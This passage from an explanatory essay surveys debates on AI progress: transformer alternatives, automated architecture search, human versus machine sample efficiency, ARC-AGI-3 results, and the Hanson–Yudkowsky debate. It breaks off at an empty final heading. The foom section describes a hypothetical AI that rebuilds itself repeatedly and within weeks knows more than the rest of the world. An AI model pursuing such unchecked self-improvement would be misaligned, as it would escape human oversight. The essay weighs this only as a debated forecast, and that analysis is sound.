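One explanation is that data and compute set the limit, so any sensible design performs about equally well. Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical model of this. They assume that text draws on a huge number of separate skills, a few common and most rare, and that a language model learns them in order of frequency. The scaling exponent then depends only on how quickly the skills become rarer, which is a property of the text, so a more capable design lowers the loss curve but can't make it steeper.

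The theory fits the near-equal exponents of hybrids and transformers, but it doesn't easily explain why the LSTM's exponent was clearly smaller on the same text. Either the small LSTM experiments produced an inaccurate exponent or a sufficiently poor design can change it. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that Gated DeltaNet performed about as well without the sign changes that are supposed to make it more capable, which is also awkward for the theory.

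Another explanation is that the rivals all learn mainly by predicting human text, so they may share whatever limit that method has. Some researchers therefore call for a new learning paradigm instead of a new architecture. Matched comparisons can't distinguish this explanation from the data-and-compute one, because they keep both the data and the training method the same.

Keeping the architecture and changing the training would be more informative, and DeepSeek did roughly that when it made R1 from V3. R1's higher scores suggest that text prediction had left a good deal of ability unused. But reinforcement learning also added new practice problems, which anyone who thinks progress is limited by data can count as data. A better experiment would put very different architectures through the same reinforcement learning and check whether they still perform equally well. Zhang and colleagues report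 that Kimi Linear kept its advantage over full attention in such training, but those two designs are closely related.

The proposed replacements may have produced close results because they resemble one another. They keep the transformer's stack of layers, and usually its feed-forward layers, and change only how some layers carry information between tokens. Developers also tend to scale up only designs that looked competitive in small tests, so those designs would perform similarly even if much better ones existed elsewhere.

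### Letting computers search

Automated search could in principle find designs that people would not think of. STAR, a 2024 system that Fichtl and colleagues describe, treats attention, recurrence and several other operations as members of one mathematical family. An evolutionary algorithm then generates designs, keeps those that score best on aims such as quality and memory use, and varies them. It found designs that beat well-tuned transformers and hybrids on several trade-offs between these aims, and one of them, slightly modified, became LFM2, a small model for devices with limited memory. However, STAR can only generate designs within the family its makers defined.

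*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) searches a much narrower space, choosing only which attention layers to swap for linear ones in trained transformers with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Among the versions whose score on a task falls by no more than 5 percent, it keeps the one with the most linear layers. In 132 of 162 combinations of model, type of linear layer and task, the result was comparable to the original or better.

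*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that has more freedom because language models write the code for each new design. One AI agent proposes a change based on published papers and earlier results. A second trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyzes the results to inform the next round. The system selects designs by their loss, their benchmark scores and another language model's judgment of their quality. It ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 hours of chip time and reportedly found 106 designs that beat leading forms of linear attention. It screened designs in models with around 20 million weights and tested the best in models with a few hundred million.

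ASI-Arch stayed close to its starting point. It began with an existing linear attention model to improve and a library of human research on the subject, and its best designs mostly recombined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions (operations that mix neighboring tokens). Its largest models were far smaller than those in which MiniMax found its hybrid's weakness.

Selecting designs at small scale is a particular problem in a search for another change as large as the transformer. In the earlier worked example, a design with a steeper scaling curve started out worse and caught up only at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs. Training a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens of text uses about 10<sup>17</sup>, so a search that ranks designs at that size would reject the steeper one. To find it, the search would have to train each candidate at several sizes and select for the slope of its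 curve. This would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Training all 1,773 of ASI-Arch's candidates with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs each would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, less than Merrill and colleagues used to train their single 7-billion-weight hybrid.

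## Whether intelligence needs a different kind of learner

Some researchers think that even with a replacement for the transformer, AI won't match people as long as it learns mainly by predicting human text. They want a new way for AI to learn, which might also require a new architecture. Their best evidence is the human brain, which learns a great deal from little data. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but AI might do most human work without learning the way people do.

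### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes the case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns to see, speak, move and reason. If he is right, evolution didn't have to produce a separate mechanism for each skill.

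He also argues that even if the cortex is less uniform than he thinks, the brain's design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of that concerns the brain.

Humans went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets with this one brain design, without modification, though none of these had much to do with life on the African savannah. A person can work out how to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without needing a redesigned brain.

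Finally, nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could do science or run a company. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered and that language models don't have it. He guesses that an AI built on it could reach human-level ability by training on one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-4. He also expects its discovery to cause a sudden jump in AI ability.

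The size of the genome supports less of this than it seems to. A reply under the essay points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but which took years of research to find. A compact design can still be hard to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search, with each animal's life as one trial.

The achievements of the one brain design are better evidence, though they took many generations and a great deal of accumulated content. They show that a general learner can reach such abilities, but not that it is the only way to reach them. Byrnes believes that language models can never do so, but says he won't defend that belief.

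### What imitation can and cannot supply

Byrnes doubts language models because he thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation gives a model broad abilities quickly, but he sees no clear way for it to go far beyond what people already know. Children can do more than imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes is confident that a language model trained only on text without grammar would not invent a grammar.

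Reinforcement learning for reasoning complicates this claim because it rewards correct answers rather than humanlike ones. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in text-prediction training, but companies have since shifted towards reinforcement learning. Byrnes responded in July 2026 with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He accepts that reinforcement learning is very important in practice but thinks imitation contributes far more.

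One of his reasons is that text prediction gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it only one verdict on a long attempt. On estimates he cites, reinforcement learning could use half of the training compute and supply only 0.01 percent of the information. In an example he made up, text prediction raises a model's chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 percent. If the starting chance is one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the two contributions in bits are:

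$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

By this measure, imitation contributed nearly all the bits. But the last 10 bits made a useless system useful, and the calculation doesn't show how much the system could improve with further reinforcement learning.

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that long reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that the original model can't solve, however many times it tries. Byrnes isn't convinced. Suppose that a solution takes 20 correct steps and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, so it would almost certainly fail in any practical number of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the chance of finishing becomes 36 percent, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

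This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the idea that human knowledge sets a ceiling. Human researchers also make discoveries by combining steps they already know, so a model that did this reliably could get well beyond its training text. Byrnes replies that mathematicians can quickly follow language models' recent results using concepts they already have. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge within days. Nobody has shown a language model doing the same in a field that people have never written about. However, chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a different kind of learner could do this in most fields either.

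### How much data people need

Dwarkesh Patel compares how much data people and models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If one word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what that person takes in, and 200 trillion is a million times.

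The gap remains after the initial training. Patel says that companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each professional skill, and that models then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most comparisons of how much data people and deep learning systems need are unfair, because people arrive with years of experience and a brain that evolution has shaped. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People evidently learn new games quickly in part because they already know a lot about the world.

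Evolution can't have supplied this knowledge the way training does, because, as Patel points out, the genome is far too small to hold a leading model's terabytes of weights. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. These could take up little space in the genome and still greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For instance, a built-in interest in faces would direct a baby's attention to useful examples without the genome having to store any particular face. Evolution may therefore explain part of the gap, but AI researchers would still have to find those settings.

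The senses provide far more data than words do. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much visual data as 10 trillion tokens of text contain. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of his figures. For example, a study of guinea-pig eyes suggests that each nerve fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. By age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, roughly 15 times the information in a leading text collection of 40 trillion tokens.

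Patel estimates that a person's sensory input up to adulthood amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At two bytes per token, 300 terabytes would be 150 trillion tokens, at least several hundred times his estimate. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends is redundant, as when someone looks at the same wall for a minute.

People born blind provide a better test than either estimate. In a comment on that essay, Byrnes says that vision probably makes up over 99 percent of sensory data, yet blind people are just as intelligent, except at tasks that require sight. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the gap. The kind of data may still matter, because blind children can touch things, ask questions and find out what happens when they act. Another comment says that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on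 their own mistakes, while a model in its initial training gets whatever text comes next.

### Would a model the size of a brain need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model if one synapse (a connection between neurons) counts as one weight. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model, a factor of 20. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula gives an idea of how much this could help. With *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text, it is:

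$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

*E* is the unavoidable loss, and *A* and *B* are constants. With the best split of compute, the term for size is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data, so the reducible loss is 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can therefore let its data term grow by a factor of 1.82 and still reach the same loss. Since that term falls with the 0.28th power of *D*, the saving in data is:

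$$\frac{D}{D'} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that size can't explain the gap. But his calculation assumes a model with the best split of compute, and companies train some models on up to 100 times as much text as that split recommends. Such a model is small for its data, so a larger one would save more. The same formula gives these savings:

| Training text for the original model | Model 20 times as large | Infinitely large model |
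|---|---|---|
| As the Chinchilla split recommends | 4.5× less data | 8.5× less data |
| 100 times as much | 45× less data | 140× less data |

Even a 140-fold saving is small compared with a gap of 50,000-fold or more. The formula may not hold for models with so many more weights than training tokens, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained no such models. A synapse may also do more or less than a weight does. Still, Patel seems right that current models would not learn as efficiently as people merely by growing to the size of a brain.

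Self-driving cars show how hard it is to compare human and machine learning fairly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience before learning to drive, and that a car's computer is too small for a very large model. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for about 32 billion compressed weights.

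Byrnes accepts that the teenager has a head start but says that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with videos and books. The essay concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn, from about two years of varied driving, to drive as well as a person. Running that experiment would do more to settle the disagreement than further estimates of how much data people receive.

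### World models and generalization

LeCun thinks that AI lacks a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that imagines the results of several possible actions before it chooses one. In simplified form, it looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ with the lowest total cost:

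$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the system's description of the situation, $f$ is the world model, and $c$ measures how far a predicted situation is from the system's goal. A robot about to push a cup could predict that the cup will fall and choose a gentler push. LeCun wants the model to predict in abstract terms, so that it can predict the fall without calculating where every shard will land. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

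Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a different complaint. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn carries over less well to new situations. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He would expect a student who practices for 100 hours and also does well to have a better career.

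Sutskever also answers the argument from evolution. Evolution may well have prepared people for seeing and moving, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly too, he suspects that they have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about how to achieve this but would not discuss them. He later wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

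LeCun proposes a specific component, a world model, and a way to use it, while Sutskever wants learning to generalize better, by whatever method. A system could have a world model and still generalize badly. EfficientZero V2, described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, learns a model of each Atari game and plans with it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 games, but on Private Eye, which rewards patient exploration, it scored 100 while people scored about 70,000. Waymo and Tesla also train their systems inside learned simulators and still need enormous amounts of data. World models clearly help, but they don't by themselves give AI the generalization Sutskever wants. Someone might also achieve better generalization with a new training method and no separate world model.

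### What AI researchers expect

In the most widely cited survey on this question, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

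Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Those who chose AGI may also differ from the other respondents.

The result is weaker support for a new learner than it first appears, because someone could think that scaling will fail and still expect current systems to succeed with a few additions. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the accompanying panel of 24 researchers named long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory (memory of particular events) among the weaknesses. Engineers might be able to add these abilities without replacing the whole system.

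Many respondents also seem to have had a different remedy in mind from Byrnes, LeCun or Sutskever. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Respondents in early 2025 therefore broadly doubted scaling, but they did not agree on what should replace or supplement it.

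### Can the missing abilities be added?

Beren Millidge, who argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress, thinks that machine learning has already found much of what the cortex does. Some of his work makes this more plausible. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which sends an error signal backwards through the network, and neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that a rule using only local signals, which neurons might be able to follow, can produce nearly the same adjustments to the network's weights.

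If Millidge is right, one of Byrnes's premises is much weaker, because engineers could have built something similar to the cortex without recognizing it, even if neuroscientists don't know how the cortex works. Byrnes replies that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, and that brains differ from language models in other ways, such as learning continually. Millidge also has doubts about systems that need so much tailored data, so his view allows that a piece may still be missing.

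*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists several possible additions, including world models, replay of past experience, and continual learning. One method it describes, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, finds pairs of related documents in the training text and teaches a model to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents for further training. Models with 3 and 6 billion weights achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. This is a substantial gain in sample efficiency for an ordinary language model, though still far from the human level.

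Most of these methods save data by using more compute. A world model lets a system practice on simulated attempts, but the system still has to compute each one. Byrnes doubts that this counts as learning from less data. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that number even if most of the games had taken place "in its head".

Byrnes and the essay both hold that language models lack reinforcement learning with a world model. Byrnes expects this to come as a new paradigm that needs very little compute, while the essay predicts that it will come from familiar methods that need more compute than today's. A transformer that planned with a learned world model and kept updating its weights would have a new learning paradigm, even if its developers didn't call it one. If AI needs such a system, it needs a different kind of learner but may not need a new architecture.

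Patel doubts that companies need human-like learning to automate common office tasks. They can train a model inefficiently once and spread the cost over billions of uses, which no employer could do with a person. He is less sure about jobs that regularly bring unfamiliar problems. He says the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that plan works, companies could automate a great deal of work, including AI research, before anyone finds a more sample-efficient learner.

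### ARC-AGI-3

The recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are the hardest for skeptics to dismiss, because the benchmark tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation in September, reported a score of 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

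This refutes the claim that commercial AI systems can't work out unfamiliar rules as they go. It also fits the prediction in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that models would need fewer examples of a new pattern as their general knowledge improved. The same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Better handling of its notes and context made a large difference, which suggests that software around a model can supply some of the abilities it lacks.

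The result doesn't show that the transformer is enough, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's architecture. It is also little evidence of how much training data is needed, since Astra learned an enormous amount before it saw the games. And a player can forget a game's rules after playing it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether learning lasts for months, as it must in a job.

In July 2026, Byrnes still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. He admits he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions, so his view is difficult to test with any benchmark. His example from 2025 would be a clearer test. If a system descended from today's language models founded a company and built it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, that kind of work would not require his brain-like learner.

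## Few large insights or many small ones: the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

The argument over whether intelligence has a simple core, as Byrnes believes, long predates language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in a series of blog posts whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view. They debated again in person in 2011, and their posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

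### How large are the missing insights?

After the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general are. Suppose that many such insights exist, and that each helps only a mind designed to use it, so human researchers can't adopt it themselves. If one team builds an AI around a powerful insight, that AI might find the next one faster than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, and repeat the process. In the extreme case, it starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world. Hanson doesn't count the general advantages of computers over brains as such insights, because every team would have them.

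This scenario is plausible only if progress in AI is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances supply most of the value. Hanson thinks it isn't, because a mind's abilities come mostly from content, the knowledge and specific skills it has picked up. A doctor's brain has much the same design as anyone else's, but she knows anatomy, drug doses and how to calm a frightened patient. Hanson said in 2011 that a group of people given better brains and left in a forest would still be outcompeted by the rest of humanity, because of the content the rest had built up. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights might be enough to take AI past the human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them would be important.

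Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But his team never became radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't redesign the brains doing the inventing.

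### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting large insights

Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave in the debate. Two concern chimpanzees, and the others concern IQ, human error, science and the habits of AI researchers.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might suggest that some general feature of a mind's design matters greatly. Hanson replied that the correlation could also arise because clever people have children together, because skills support one another, or because brains differ in some general chemical resource. Similarly, a faster clock makes a computer run every program faster without changing its design. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice the average scientific output with a brain less than twice the average size. But von Neumann presumably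 had the ordinary human brain design, so this suggests that large gains are possible without a new architecture.

Yudkowsky also pointed to specific failures of human reasoning. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and many fail a simple puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. He admits that no single study proves the human mind is badly designed, and that his view is an impression from long acquaintance with the field. Hanson answered that every mind has to trade off accuracy against speed and resource use, that biases may do little harm in real choices, and that cheaper computing will make minds more reliable without any new insight. There is surely room for improvement above the human level, as pocket calculators already show for multiplication, but that improvement could come from one large insight or many small ones.

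The invention of science allowed progress in many fields at once, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that general insights can be powerful. Hanson replied that science needed enough people and communication, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change. Yudkowsky agrees that brains didn't change, so science is only an analogy for an architectural insight. He argues in his 2013 paper that farming, science and computers all brought gains even though people couldn't use those gains to redesign their own brains, and that an AI able to redesign itself should improve faster.

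The remaining reason was that researchers trying to build general AI worked on architectures and shared little content. Hanson considered this weak evidence, because the vast majority of AI researchers were collecting small insights, and because adding a little to someone else's large project doesn't advance an academic career.

Two years after the debate, Yudkowsky led with an argument that isn't on Hanson's list. Evolution works by random mutation and has no foresight, yet it kept improving the brains of human ancestors with no sign of slowing down. In a comparison he calls heavily oversimplified, it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If evolution kept finding improvements without foresight, intelligent designers should find more. That is a fair reason to think better designs exist, but steady improvement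 through many mutations over millions of years looks more like many small insights than a few large ones.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's strongest argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have been to the moon, and chimpanzees could not work as scientists no matter how well someone taught them. He concludes that humans have a much better brain architecture.

Hanson credits culture instead. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said a person without culture wouldn't be much more capable than a chimpanzee. He thinks culture took off because a few abilities improved modestly, such as watching what others do, mapping their movements onto one's own, controlling the hands precisely and making distinct sounds. He bases this on the research literature, and says human and chimpanzee brains look much the same even in fine detail.

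A simple model shows how a modest improvement could have an enormous effect. Suppose that each generation discovers *n* new skills, passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows, and makes further discoveries in proportion *g* to its existing knowledge *K*:

$$K_{t+1} = (r + g)\,K_t + n$$

In a population where *g* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.97, their sum is 0.99, and knowledge levels off at 100*n*, where each generation forgets as much as it discovers. In a second population with the same *g* but an *r* of 0.99, the sum is 1.01 and knowledge never levels off. After 1,000 generations it reaches about 2.1 million *n*, roughly 20,000 times as much as in the first population. The populations differ only by two percentage points in how well each generation copies the last, so anyone who judged their brains by their achievements would greatly overestimate how much the brains differed.

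Yudkowsky takes this explanation seriously and accepts that the more of humanity's success one credits to numbers and writing, the less remains for better brains to explain. But he thinks culture depends on brains that can hold its content. Even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, he doubts that they would understand linear algebra in a million years. Hanson answered a similar point by saying that people of low ability can't do the most demanding jobs either, and nobody has reason to think they lack a special architecture. As for simple jobs, he argued that most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them, which is why people have domesticated so few species. This explains why chimpanzees don't work in factories, but not why they can't learn algebra. Hanson told AI Impacts that chimpanzees plausibly still lack something,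 despite some remarkable success in teaching them.

Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky doubts that size alone explains much, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. He finds it more interesting that the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Human brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

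This is the biological counterpart of a scale-dependent improvement, and the transformer seems to have been one too. But growing culture could have had the same effect, because a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn from other people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the fossil record provides very little quantitative evidence on this.

The two men also disagree about whether a gain of this size could happen again. Hanson sees the start of cultural accumulation as a one-time event. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have gone only a little way past the threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly, while AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. He also asks why the printing press and the Industrial Revolution brought such large returns if speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit. In the model above, raising *r* + *g* from 1.01 to 1.05 cuts the doubling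 time of knowledge from about 70 generations to 14, so much can remain to be gained after the threshold. But Yudkowsky allows that the first step from no accumulation to a little might matter more than all the later ones.

Language models already learn human culture from their training text, so AI doesn't have to repeat that part of human history. However, when one copy of a model works something out in use, the other copies don't normally learn it. A system that learned continually and shared the results with all its copies might cross a similar threshold, perhaps with a network much like today's.

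### Hanson's reasons for thinking large insights rare

Hanson gave five reasons of his own. The best supported is that, according to research on innovation, most value comes from many small improvements, and the few broad ones usually need many small ones to work. As an example, he told AI Impacts that the biggest jumps in the speed or energy efficiency of the best available locomotive since about 1800 were only a small part of the total improvement. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he expects progress in it to be at least as spread out across many small improvements.

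Hanson acknowledges exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. A reader of his blog pointed out that the atomic bomb took many small steps, and its explosive yield stayed at zero until together they produced 22 kilotons. Small insights can therefore add up to a jump. AI also has at least one candidate for a large insight, the transformer, though estimates of its share of past efficiency gains range from a fifth to nearly three quarters.

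Hanson also argues from history. The first humans, farms and factories did not immediately allow a larger population, he says, but each made the population that could be supported grow faster. He infers that any improvement in brain design must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. Three cases are few to generalize from, and Yudkowsky objects to this style of forecasting because people who choose different historical comparisons get different answers and have no way to settle which is right.

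Hanson also reports that older AI researchers see little new in proposed architectures, which nearly always rearrange old concepts. The transformer also largely rearranged old concepts, yet it was very valuable, so a lack of novelty is poor evidence that an advance is small.

His fourth reason concerns Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Its author, Doug Lenat, decided that it needed more content rather than a better architecture, and then built Cyc, an enormous database of facts entered by hand. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would have only a network of symbols that referred to nothing. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.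 Systems that learn from ordinary text have since overtaken Cyc, which discredits Lenat's method but not his belief that a capable AI has to know a great deal.

Finally, Hanson argued that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with much more computing power. This forecast held up very well. AlexNet, an image-recognition system, started the deep learning boom in 2012. It was a much larger version of an old type of neural network, run on graphics processors. From then until 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

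### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from expert games, with one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and started with only the rules of Go. It played against itself, searching ahead before each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner of the game and the moves the search selected, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in three days and became the strongest version up to then.

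AlphaGo Zero had discarded all human knowledge of how to play Go well, including the *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that players had developed over centuries. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson, who had expected accumulated content to prevent such rapid gains. He added that one laboratory had done it with a simple system, without buying specialized parts from many suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general intelligence and that Go is a closed game suited to self-play, but said progress had been faster than even he would have predicted.

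Hanson replied that computers have long had simple tools that far outperform humans on narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He expects broad abilities to require complicated combinations of many tools. In his view, a general AI would resemble a national economy, which grows fairly smoothly even though individual firms' products sometimes improve in jumps.

Hanson also argued that one large advance is weak evidence of how lumpy progress is in general, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 advances is large if AI is like other fields, and 1 in 20 if it is unusually lumpy. Among 200 advances, the chance of at least one large one is 87 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second. Someone who gave the lumpy view a 20 percent chance should therefore raise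 that only to about 22 percent after seeing at least one large advance.

Two large advances in a row would be much more informative, as Hanson says. The chance of this happening somewhere among the 200 is about 2 percent if AI is ordinary and 38 percent if it is lumpy, so seeing it would raise the same person's belief that AI is lumpy from 20 percent to about 83 percent. The argument is sound, but it accounts only for the size of AlphaGo Zero's advance. Yudkowsky also cited as evidence that the system had done better without human content.

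Other details make AlphaGo's jump less impressive. By one estimate, Go programs had been improving by about one stone of handicap a year since 1980. An early AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to that trend. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter added that Go had not been a competitive industry, and that we should expect larger jumps where few people have been investing.

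Go may also be a poor guide to other tasks. AlphaStar, DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II, began by learning from human games. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point to Yudkowsky's about GPT-2 and GPT-3, writing that a simple transformer with a lot of compute beat all sorts of specialized programs. These models are good evidence that a general method can replace specialized designs, but they learned from an enormous amount of human text, so they also support Hanson's view of content.

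### The citation test

Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a field with unusually large advances should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. He quoted a paper in *Science* which found that the distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. On that scale, 200 citations in a field that averages 20 count the same as 30 in a field that averages 3. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look about as lumpy as other fields.

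However, citations may not measure the size of an advance. Hanson himself mentions that they might depend on its rank within the field instead. Suppose that the three best advances in one field are worth 100, 2 and 1, and in another they are worth 3, 2 and 1. If researchers cite the best work most, regardless of how much better it is, the two fields could have identical citation curves even though the first is far lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it.

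The paper he quotes lends this possibility some support. It describes a model in which papers attract new citations partly because they already have many, and attract fewer as they age. This process could produce similar citation curves in every field, whatever the sizes of the underlying advances. Hanson told AI Impacts that mathematics has core results that are "very lumpy and powerful", but that its citations follow the same distribution as those of other fields. He concludes that mathematics isn't lumpier than other fields by this measure, but the measure may fail to detect lumpiness. Citation counts also leave out whatever AI companies keep secret. Data on the value of patents, which Hanson suggested later, would be more direct evidence, and so would experiments that measure each change's compute-equivalent gain.

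### How their predictions turned out

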